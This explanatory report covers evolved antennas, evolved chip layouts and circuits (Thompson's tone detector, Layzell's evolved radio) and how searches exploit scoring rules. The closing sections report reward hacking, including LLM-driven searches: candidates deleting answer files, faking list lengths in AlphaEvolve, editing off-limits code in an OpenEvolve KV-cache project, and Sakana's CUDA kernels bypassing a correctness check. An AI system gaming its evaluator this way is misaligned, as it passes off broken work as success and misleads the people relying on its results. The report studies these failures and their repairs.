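The first factor penalises antennas that reflect too much of the signal instead of radiating it. The second measures how far the gain, the strength of the signal in a given direction, falls short of its target. The third is a scaled count of the directions in which the gain is below the permitted minimum. Once an antenna met the reflection requirement, reducing reflection further improved its score less, and slightly beyond the requirement it stopped improving the score at all. This kept the search from favouring antennas that perfected one quality at the expense of the others.

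According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, the team ran two evolutionary algorithms with different encodings and built the best antenna from each. During flight tests of these antennas, NASA changed the orbit, and the antenna also had to work in directions close to straight up. The four-armed design could not do this, because its symmetry left no signal directly overhead. Running the search for more generations would not have helped, because every candidate had the same symmetry.

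Linden and colleagues changed the encoding to a single arm and banned branches, which had proved hard to build accurately. They also replaced the count of weak directions with a measure of how evenly the antenna radiates all the way round, because the satellites spin. Changing the software and evolving a new design took less than a month. Tests in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves confirmed that the antenna met the requirements, and it flew on 22 March 2006.

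Each satellite carried two antennas. In tests on a model of the satellite, two conventional antennas designed by a contractor were 38% efficient, two evolved antennas were 93% efficient, and one of each was 80% efficient. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the conventional one. Only one contractor's design was compared, so a different engineer might have narrowed the gap.

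### Radio chips with unfamiliar shapes

Radio amplifiers need metal structures that pass a signal from one part to the next with little loss. Engineers usually choose a known shape and adjust its dimensions. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), from Princeton, describes a search through nearly arbitrary shapes, using a neural network as the surrogate, a fast substitute for electromagnetic simulation. The researchers used this method to design part of an amplifier for 30 to 100 GHz. The finished amplifier worked from 30 to 94 GHz, with a maximum output between 47 and 89 milliwatts depending on the frequency.

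Some of the Princeton designs certainly come from evolution. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write that the search for such layouts often uses a genetic algorithm, and such an algorithm produced 15 of the layouts in their study. The group also uses other methods, such as the reinforcement learning in *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design*, so "designed by AI" does not always mean evolved.

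Zhou, Chang and their colleagues used the evolutionary version to design their amplifier. They simulated 5,000 random layouts of their 225 tiles, then rotated and flipped them to quadruple the number of training examples. They trained a neural network on these examples to serve as the surrogate. A genetic algorithm then searched for a layout that kept the resistance presented to the amplifier's two transistors within 10% of the target from 1.8 to 2.6 GHz. It regularly added new random candidates to keep the population varied.

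A full simulation of the chosen layout agreed well with the network's predictions, and the team built the amplifier. From 1.9 to 2.5 GHz it produced about 25 watts, with an efficiency of 51–63% at full power and 48–54% at a quarter of that power. The small-signal measurements also matched the simulation, apart from a slight shift at the top of the frequency range. The neural network's errors therefore did little harm here, and the full simulation and the measurements would have exposed any harmful ones.

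A circuit can work in hardware even if engineers don't understand its layout. Zhou and Sengupta write that people find these structures hard to interpret and therefore hard to debug. If the search fails or a finished chip behaves differently from its simulation, engineers have no established way to find the cause.

In November 2026 they tested whether a language model could help. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 text versions of layouts, without a calculator or simulator, and asked it to describe each layout as a circuit of familiar components. It traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, which included random and hand-drawn ones. Its predictions followed the general shape of the simulated response but placed features at frequencies about 16% too low. It recognised the intended frequency of only three of the eight evolved designs in this part of the test.

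Claude then tried to repair seven other evolved designs that had missed their specifications. It could change up to 12 tiles and run five simulations per design. All seven improved, and five met their specifications. In one design, Claude found a large piece of metal connected only to ground. Changing two tiles connected it to the signal path instead and cut the loss from 0.80 to 0.46 decibels, compared with the 0.42 Claude had predicted.

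Claude made its first edits before seeing the results of any of its changes, and they improved all seven designs, so it was not relying only on trial and error. But Zhou and Sengupta did not test how well a simple search would do with the same number of tiles and simulations. The repairs are promising, but without that comparison they do not show how much the explanations contributed.

### Why evolution on chips faded and returned

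Intrinsic evolution on FPGAs relied heavily on one product line, the Xilinx XC6200. Its configuration format was public, and no string of bits could damage the chip, so a search could safely load random genotypes. Xilinx discontinued the line in the late 1990s. Makers of later FPGAs documented their formats poorly or kept them secret, and researchers largely gave up changing the bits directly.

Many engineers turned to virtual reconfigurable circuits. An engineer first uses the manufacturer's normal software to load an array of programmable elements into the FPGA, and the search then changes only their settings. Mrazek and Vasicek explain that this makes switching between candidates very fast and lets engineers design the elements for a particular task. But the search can no longer rewire the chip freely, so it can't use most of the physical effects that attracted Thompson.

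Closed formats were one obstacle for the pioneers, who had hoped to evolve complex circuits. Mrazek and Vasicek think the most serious limit is probably the growing amount of computation needed to evaluate candidates.

Open-source tools have made direct evolution possible again, so researchers can run experiments like those at Sussex on chips that anyone can buy. Project IceStorm, which began in 2015, worked out and published the configuration format of a family of small FPGAs made by Lattice. The first tools were slow, partly because the search had to call several separate programs for each candidate. Newer software does the whole job in one program and writes straight to the FPGA instead of going through flash memory, which makes reconfiguration 130 times as fast. If loading one candidate used to take a second, loading 250,000 would have taken almost three days and would now take about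 half an hour.

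## The evolved tone detector and the evolved radio

Two experiments at the University of Sussex are the classic examples of unconstrained evolution on real hardware. In one, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit with no clock that distinguishes two audio tones. In the other, Paul Layzell tried to evolve oscillators and found that some of his high-scoring circuits were amplifying radio signals. Both results are genuine, but some later accounts exaggerate how strange they were.

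### The tone detector's task

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the first search to evolve an FPGA's configuration directly on the chip. The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a grid of 64 by 64 logic cells, and the search could change only a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell connects to its four neighbours. Eighteen bits set what the cell computes and what it sends in each direction, which can be its own result or a signal passed on from another neighbour. The genotype for 100 cells is therefore 1,800 bits long and allows about 10⁵⁴² configurations.

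The circuit had one input and one output. The input received a 1 kHz or 10 kHz square wave, which jumps between a low and a high voltage. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one of these tones and at 0 volts for the other. A circuit like this could decode data that arrives over a telephone line as two tones.

A circuit with a clock could do the task easily by counting the ticks between one rise of the wave and the next. Without a clock, an engineer would normally add a capacitor that charges slowly through a resistor and use the charging time as a reference. Thompson's circuits had neither, only cells that respond within a few nanoseconds. One cycle of the tones lasts 0.1 or 1 millisecond, roughly 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

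The search used an ordinary genetic algorithm, starting with 50 random genotypes. Each generation kept the best candidate unchanged and filled the other 49 places with offspring. On average, the best candidate had twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Crossover took place 70% of the time, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per genotype.

To test a candidate, the apparatus reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. At five seconds per test, the 250,000 tests in a run of 5,000 generations with 50 candidates each take 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 and a half days. This fits Thompson's report that the experiment took two to three weeks, including time to save data.

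### How the score worked

During each burst, an analogue circuit called an integrator added up the output voltage over time, so its reading was high if the output had been high for most of the burst. The fitness function compared the readings for the two tones:

fitness = (1/10) · |k₁ · (sum of the five readings at 1 kHz) − k₂ · (sum of the five readings at 10 kHz)|

A candidate scores well if its average output differs strongly between the tones. The vertical bars remove the sign of the difference, so either tone can produce the high output. Thompson recommends leaving such choices open because a search finds a solution more easily when more solutions exist.

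The constants k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973 corrected for a small bias in the apparatus. A candidate that connects its input directly to its output, like a piece of wire, should score zero, because a square wave is high half the time at any frequency and the readings for the two tones should therefore be equal. In practice the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so the constants differ by about 0.7% to compensate. When Thompson set both constants to 1, wire-like circuits received a small score for doing nothing useful, and the search got stuck on them.

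The score also had to reward very small improvements. In earlier experiments, the evaluator checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a 1, and those searches failed. With the integrator, a circuit scores better if its output is high even slightly more often for one tone than for the other.

### From a constant output to a working detector

An oscilloscope, which draws a voltage as a curve over time, stayed connected to the chip's output throughout the run. It showed how the best circuit changed:

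| Generation | Output at 1 kHz | Output at 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always high | Always high |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple |
| 650 | Mostly high, with occasional dips | Copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady, high | Copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
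| 3,500 | Low | High |

Rare spikes remained until about generation 4,100. The last 900 generations brought no visible change.

None of the 50 initial random circuits could do any part of the task. The best scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise. By generation 1,100 the circuit gave a clean response to one tone, but later generations lost it. A copy of a square wave averages half the full voltage, so a circuit that is steady for one tone and copies the other achieves only half the possible difference in average voltage between the tones. An untidy circuit that is mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other can score higher. Later the two tones swapped roles, which the fitness function permitted.

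The ripple at generation 220 was an early sign that the circuit was not working as digital logic. It was faster than the chip's gates can switch between 0 and 1, so the voltage only wobbled a little below its normal high level. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally goes all the way high or low, and engineers follow design rules to keep it at one of those two levels. Evolution had connected the gates in loops that break those rules. Thompson writes that the output at generation 2,550 would have looked absurd to a digital designer.

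The population had become genetically similar before its scores began to rise, and most of the progress came after that, as a group of closely related circuits changed together. This differs from how genetic algorithms are often thought to work, which is mainly by combining good parts from a varied population.

### What the finished circuit depended on

Thompson next worked out which of the 100 cells the detector needed. He traced every connection back from the output, which ruled out about half the circuit. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, measured the fitness again and left the cell fixed if the score did not fall. Fixing some cells had an effect too small to measure individually, but the damage became clear once several of them were fixed. To check those cells, he watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes.

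Of the thirty-two cells that remained, a few had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the detector worked less well without them. Holding the ones in the top left corner at a constant value had a minor effect, such as an occasional unwanted pulse or a short delay when the tone changed. Doing the same to one at the bottom right severely impaired the detector. Two of the circuit's active connections passed through that cell, but no neighbour used the cell's own result. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

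He also varied the chip's temperature, heating it with a nearby 60-watt light bulb and cooling it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The chip's case had been at about 31 ± 5 °C during evolution, and the detector worked perfectly across that range. At the middle of the range, it also handled tones that had not been used during evolution, and its output stayed low below 1.6 kHz and high above 4.5 kHz. Heating or cooling the chip shifted these limits. At 43.0 °C the output occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment during the 10 kHz tone, and at 23.5 °C it rose briefly to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone.

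In the third test, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best candidate's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations, which take about seven hours, restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original region, its best candidate again did worse, but another member worked perfectly.

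Retellings often describe these limits as complete failures. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions, but measurements show that it behaved perfectly over a range of 10 degrees and declined gradually beyond it. That range is still narrow compared with the roughly ±60 °C that Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, gives for most commercial chips. Layzell also writes that the detector "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip. However, Thompson reported a loss of 7% on another area, and a later test on a second chip found worse performance rather than complete failure.

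As for the detector's small size, Thompson concedes that a brilliant human designer might match it.

### How the detector tells the tones apart

In 1999 Thompson and Layzell published a detailed analysis of the circuit. They began by treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate, though they knew this could not fully describe the circuit, and drew a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. All three contain loops, in which a gate's output travels through the circuit back to its own input.

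Loops can oscillate, but some gates can cut them. An AND gate with one input at 0, for example, outputs 0 whatever arrives at its other input. When the tone detector's input goes high, a cascade of such gates cuts every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in those parts settle at fixed values and stay there until the input goes low. Meanwhile, part C, which drives the output, holds its last value.

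The output changed only immediately after the input fell, so the two researchers tried single pulses in place of continuous tones. A 1 kHz square wave stays high for 500 microseconds at a time, and a 10 kHz wave for 50. After one short pulse the output went high, and after one long pulse it went low. Either way it settled within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The evolutionary run had never tested single pulses, so this ability was a by-product.

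It was also very hard to explain. The logic stops changing 20 nanoseconds into the pulse, yet the output at the end depends on whether the pulse lasted 50 microseconds or 500. Thompson and Layzell therefore looked for hidden activity:

- They measured the chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages inside it change. During the pulse it fell back to its resting level.
- They connected internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. Some of these connections stopped the detector from working. But they managed to observe at least one signal in every loop while it still worked, and none of them changed during the pulse.
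- They built a trap for extremely short pulses out of two spare cells. It caught nothing in any of the loops.

These tests ruled out a slow rhythm made from fast oscillations. Two oscillations with nearly the same frequency drift in and out of step, and this beat can be thousands of times slower than either. This explanation was plausible because an oscillator that Thompson had evolved earlier in a simulator used such a beat to keep time, as Layzell recounts. The researchers also ruled out metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1 before it settles, and the slow warming of the chip by its own current.

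They then tried to reproduce the circuit outside the FPGA. It never worked in simulation, no matter how they varied the delays and stray capacitance. A copy built from separate chips, with similar relative delays, also failed. The circuit evidently relied on some property of the FPGA that neither version reproduced.

Some of the best evidence came from the circuit's ancestors. The researchers went back to the first candidate that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output kept oscillating at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed, even though the two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as where a cell took an input it did not use, which should make no difference in digital logic.

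The final circuit contains a refined version of the same mechanism. When a pulse ends, part A begins to oscillate in one of two ways, and parts B and C turn the difference during the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell successfully simulated this stage. This stage depends on the exact delays of the signals from A to B and C, and all the unconnected cells lie on or right beside the paths of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip, so it is fairly clear that the cells fine-tune the delays.

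The researchers could not explain how the length of the pulse sets the starting state of part A. They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charges or discharges while the logic stands still, but they could not confirm it. They understood how the detector turns a tiny physical difference into a clean output, but not where that difference comes from, so the common statement that nobody knows how the detector works is only partly right.

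The researchers also considered whether a circuit with feedback might suddenly change its behaviour after working for a long time. They judged this highly unlikely in the tone detector, because every high half of the input wave forces the logic back to the same fixed state. With the tones the circuit was evolved for, this happens at least a thousand times a second, so an error cannot build up in the feedback loops from one cycle to the next.

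This reasoning is convincing for the logic but less complete for the unknown physical effect. That effect must carry information through the pulse while the logic is static, so the reset does not affect it. A reset also does not protect the circuit from changes in temperature or from ageing.

### Replications on modern chips

Such experiments stopped for about two decades because the XC6200 line ended. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived them on a Lattice iCE40, whose configuration format Project IceStorm had published. They used 96 logic blocks without a clock. Each block has 864 configuration bits, far more than a cell of Thompson's chip, so they let the search change only the small share of bits that set which neighbouring blocks a block takes input from and what it computes.

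The first experiment was to evolve a circuit whose output voltage swings as widely and quickly as possible, to check that the method worked. The second was to evolve an oscillator with a set frequency, a task from Thompson's earlier work. The evaluator counted the pulses in one second, and the score was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target and n the count. A score of 0.25 means the count is off by four pulses. The best circuit scored 0.25 after 70 generations and reached 1 within the next five.

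On the oscilloscope, however, the voltage stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and over longer periods the frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. The score had rewarded the right number of pulses in one second, whether or not they were evenly spaced.

This oscillator also behaved differently when Whitley and colleagues loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, far from the frequency on the original chip. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit did not start until it had warmed up for several minutes.

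The chips differed little. When the team loaded a simple hand-designed ring oscillator onto four of them, its frequency ranged only from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Yet small differences between chips were enough to stop the evolved oscillator completely. The popular story of a circuit that works on only one chip therefore fits the evolved oscillator much better than it fits the tone detector.

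Whitley and colleagues were still working on the tone detector when they published. Loading one candidate took them about 3.5 seconds, so loading 250,000 would have taken ten days. A group in Leipzig succeeded first, using the much faster loading described in the previous section. In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) present a tone detector that they evolved on an iCE40 by repeating Thompson's experiment. The replication is important because it shows that evolving a tone detector does not require the chip Thompson used, which was a pre-release version of one that soon went out of production.

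The same three researchers have also made the configuration files smaller, which can save more than 11 hours in an experiment with 250,000 loads, according to *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (2022). *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes a search that avoids loading whole configurations. It changes only what each node of an unclocked network computes, using elements that the FPGA can reprogram while it runs, and finishes within hours to days.

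### Evolving an oscillator from ten transistors

The analysis of the tone detector showed that measuring what happens inside an FPGA is difficult. Layzell therefore built a test board called the evolvable motherboard, with about 1,500 electronic switches. Components plug into the board, and the switches can connect their pins in any combination. Measuring instruments can reach every connection point, unlike those inside a chip.

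Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes how Layzell used the board to evolve 25 kHz oscillators from ten transistors. An ordinary oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to make on a chip, so an oscillator without them would be useful. The tone detector had suggested that evolution could find other ways to keep time.

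Transistors oscillate only under precise electrical conditions, which a random circuit almost never meets. In preliminary runs Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He then added a reward for any output signal at all, even noise, to get it started. The resulting fitness function was

fitness = a + k · (f_min/f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output signal and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are f_min and f_max. The constant k is set so that a perfectly steady oscillation at 25 kHz adds 3 points. One that wavers between 20 and 25 kHz, with an average of 22.5, would add about 2.2. The evaluator took a sample every 100 microseconds, so the measurement lasted 2 milliseconds.

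Layzell had anticipated one way the surroundings could produce a false score. Mains electricity in Britain alternates at 50 Hz, and a circuit can easily pick up its hum. So a candidate whose output was below 60 Hz received only the *a* term and no credit for its frequency.

Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, meaning they produced an oscillator with a frequency within 1% of the target and a signal of at least 100 millivolts. These were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency.

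The circuits were hard to explain. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%, so the timing depended partly on the individual components. Layzell found that a typical circuit did not use beats. He also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance he expected them to contain, but the simulated versions did not oscillate. The switches almost certainly contributed, since they are also made of transistors and have their own resistance and capacitance, but he could measure them only from the outside.

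### The circuits that picked up radio signals

Some other circuits had high scores but did not oscillate stably. The oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal of about 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory.

The fitness function had made this possible in two steps. The reward for signal strength favoured amplifiers, even if they amplified only noise. Once a circuit amplified well enough, it could pick up signals from the air, and some of these were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn points for frequency as well. The frequency meter responded to any signal above 10 millivolts, so even faint ones counted.

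A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, because otherwise the weak signal would drain away. The board's printed copper tracks served as the aerial, and the input was a switch in the off position, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. An experiment confirmed that many of the non-oscillating circuits had an input this sensitive. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed up, but it fell again if the person was connected to earth.

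Half the runs produced oscillators. The radio circuits scored highly, but their signals were well below 100 millivolts, too weak to count as successes. Both facts are lost when the story is shortened, as it often is, to an oscillator that turned out to be a radio. The evidence that the signals came from the computers is also less direct than the rest, and Bird and Layzell introduce their explanation with "it seems".

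They were more interested in the radio as a discovery than as a failure. Nobody had given the search a radio sensor or any information about radio waves. They compare this with the small bones of the mammalian ear, which began as part of the gills of fish and later supported the jaw. They know of only one earlier device that acquired a new sense in this way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask passed electric currents through a dish of iron salt solution, in which fine metal threads grew and dissolved. He increased the current whenever the threads responded as he wished, and in about half a day they could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

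Bird and Layzell argue that a simulator could not have produced either device. The simulator's programmer decides which outside influences can reach the circuit, so a candidate circuit can use only those. Their argument is sound for physical influences such as radio waves.

### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

Layzell's first experiments on the board had already shown how far a circuit's dependencies could extend. The search had two transistors available to build a NOT gate, which turns a high input into a low output and vice versa. After about 2,500 generations, it produced a gate that scored around 133,000 out of a possible 140,000.

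The gate did not use the 0-volt supply line, so it seemed to have no path for current to reach ground and should not have worked. Layzell was watching the output with an oscilloscope, which passes a very small current to ground, and this provided the missing path. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. The gate worked in a simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, which confirmed the explanation.

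The same gate did not depend on individual transistors. Its score hardly changed when Layzell swapped them for others. A circuit can pass one robustness test and still fail completely under a condition nobody thought to test.

In a related run, Layzell started the search from a poor hand-designed NOT gate. The search tripled the gate's score without changing the basic design, mainly by connecting the transistor to the 0-volt line through every free switch. It used the switches, which were there to make connections, as adjustable resistors, since each closed switch has a resistance of about 50 ohms or more and several in parallel have less resistance than one.

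A few of the later oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains, even though the laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive filters against such disturbances. Further tests showed that the circuits did not need the iron. When Layzell loaded a circuit onto the board again, it started to oscillate whether the iron was on or off.

The circuit started only if the board set its switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell infer that it relied on some initial condition, perhaps an electric charge that only this sequence left behind. The tiny jolt from unplugging the iron probably disturbed the circuit, and it could not recover until the loading procedure had set it up again. Every candidate went through the same procedure during evolution, so an oscillator that needed this sequence could score as well as one that could start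 by itself.

### Anything that affects the measurement

Bird and Layzell conclude from these cases that unconstrained evolution on hardware may exploit any physical property that can influence the circuit's behaviour, including properties of its surroundings. This is because the evaluator measures a voltage that depends on the chip, the test board, the instruments and the room as well as the evolved configuration, and selection cannot separate their contributions.

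A candidate can use an influence that is present whenever the evaluator takes a measurement, even if it is absent at other times. The radio signals had to stay steady for only 2 milliseconds. The oscilloscope was always plugged in, and the switches always closed in the same order. The temperature varied by about 10 degrees during Thompson's experiment, and his detector could cope with that much variation but no more. He concluded that future searches should test every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, which would help make the evolved designs robust.

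Precautions against particular influences cover only those the experimenter has thought of. Layzell excluded mains hum, which every electronics engineer knows about, but the search produced a circuit that used signals from the computers instead.

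## When the search exploits the scoring rule

The circuits that picked up radio signals are scoring exploits, candidates that earn high scores without doing what the experimenter wanted. Exploits also occur in searches that run entirely in software, where people wrote every rule of the test.

### Why exploits are common

The experimenter's intentions influence an evolutionary search only through the fitness function. If a sound design scores 90 and an exploit scores 95, selection favours the exploit.

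Lehman and colleagues also point out that an exploit is often easier to reach than the intended solution. Walking requires a simulated creature to have limbs and a controller that moves them in the right order, whereas gaining speed by falling over only requires it to be tall, and each small increase in height raises its score a little.

How easily the search can reach a solution also affects which sound solutions it finds. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook design steers gently left and right, which requires a delicate balance between the light sensors and the wheels, so only a tiny share of genotypes produce it. Far more genotypes make a robot spin its way towards the light, and some of the evolved robots did this. Spinning was a good solution because it still worked at high speed and was less affected by differences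 between robots.

A search also tests far more designs than a person would. Suppose one new candidate in 10,000 contains an exploit. If candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of N contains an exploit is 1 − 0.9999^N. That is 0.2% for 20 designs that an engineer tries by hand, but more than 99% for a run of 50,000. If the exploit's descendants then double every generation, they fill a population of 100 within seven generations.

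Lehman and colleagues connect these failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. A fitness function can rank ordinary designs correctly and still fail on extreme ones. Average speed is a reasonable measure of how well creatures walk when all of them walk. It stops being reasonable when the population includes towers that topple over, and selecting for speed makes those towers more common.

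### A collection of surprises

To gather their anecdotes, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. They sorted these into four categories:

- Misspecified fitness functions, which reward something other than what the experimenter had in mind.
- Unintended debugging, in which candidates exploit a bug in a simulator or in hardware.
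- Exceeded expectations, in which the search finds a legitimate solution that nobody had considered or thought possible.
- Convergence with biology, in which a search arrives at something that also exists in nature, such as parasites or opposing muscles.

Most of the exploits are in the first two categories. The collection is good evidence that exploits take many forms, since the people who ran the experiments supplied the accounts. It cannot show how often they occur, because the organisers picked the most striking stories. The published literature is no better guide to this, because papers by convention report the final successful experiment and leave out the failed attempts that led to it.

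### Six exploits and their repairs

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks that moved their joints. Their fitness was their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement, but they became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed the test by giving each creature time to collapse before the measurement began, so the initial fall no longer counted towards its speed.

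GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code, with a fitness function that counts how many tests each candidate passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. A human programmer would never submit such a repair, so the test writers had not thought to exclude it. Also checking that the output contains the same numbers as the input would close this loophole.

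In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although their code was plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files, and the scoring program gave full marks when it had nothing to compare against, so every candidate tested afterwards got a perfect score too. Starting each test from a fresh copy of the evaluator's files would prevent one candidate's actions from changing the scores of the others.

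To study another effect separately, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves) from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

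Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

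In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a control program for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program adjusts the pressure on the drums. He expected a long search, but programs with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These programs applied so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot. A check for overflow would have rejected these programs. Feldt later proposed using evolution deliberately to find bugs in software.

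Christian Gagné and his colleagues used evolutionary search to design a system of lenses. Their best design was twice as good as two families of solutions that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Engineers know that a lens has to fit inside an instrument, but the specification did not include this requirement. An upper limit on thickness would have excluded the design.

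### Exploits in AlphaEvolve experiments

When a language model writes the mutations, exploits still appear. The Gemini probe study, for example, found programs that earned credit by crashing servers.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Exploits were a frequent problem. One participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". The evidence comes mainly from interviews and messages, so it is better for identifying kinds of exploit than for estimating how often they occur.

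In one experiment, a program defined its own type of list and changed how that list's length was computed. Python finds an object's length by running code that belongs to the object, so a candidate can return a list that gives the evaluator a false length. AlphaEvolve does not let candidates edit the evaluation function, but that rule alone does not stop this method, which leaves the function unchanged. An evaluator can prevent the exploit by accepting only plain numbers and text and rebuilding the list itself.

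The mathematicians also had to decide how much partial credit to give. One wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. Counting only complete solutions gave the search almost no guidance, so a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested giving credit for cutting most of the edges, with a high penalty for each one missed. The mathematician had warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. Partial credit can guide a search towards a solution, but it can also keep rewarding designs that will never become one, and Layzell's reward for signal strength did both. Some users therefore separately tracked the best score among solutions that violated no constraints.

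### A missing slice in a cache program

A language model stores numbers for every token in its prompt so that it does not have to recompute them for each new word. With long prompts this store, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. Poudel, Wu and colleagues used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that decide which tokens to drop from the cache (*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, 2026). They scored the programs by the model's accuracy on a set of long-prompt tasks.

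Two runs produced programs that scored 95.6 when the task was to discard 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with the whole cache, so the small loss was suspicious. Inspection showed that both programs kept every token.

The cause was a five-character deletion. Suppose that four tokens, numbered 0 to 3, have importance scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, and the program should keep two. The original code reordered the token numbers so that the best two came last, giving 0, 2, 3, 1, and then kept the last two. The mutation deleted the code that selected the last two, so the program returned all four. The evaluator never counted the tokens, so it scored the result as excellent compression.

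The exploit had made both programs look almost perfect. When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing step and tested them again, one scored 68.2, slightly below the 69.2 of an existing method, ChunkKV, and the other scored 27.0. The best program from the whole project scored 84.6.

A longer run failed in a similar way, but this time the mutation changed code that comments had marked as off limits. By round 1,073, the search had found a sound program that scored 90.7. In round 1,264, a new program scored 95.6 because a mutation had removed the same step from the selection function, and the search discarded the sound program. OpenEvolve's standard prompt to the language model left out any explanation of the off-limits markers, and the software that applied the edits did not enforce them.

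Poudel and colleagues now check that each program returns the right number of distinct, valid tokens before they measure accuracy. A program that fails this check is invalid and gets no score. They also propose a change of about ten lines that would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the marked area.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that evolves CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Each kernel had to match the output of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and was scored on how much faster it ran. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* speedups of up to 381 times for one operation, although the median over all 250 tasks was only 1.34 times.

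Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. By 24 February, Sakana AI had acknowledged that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In a number of cases, the exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check.

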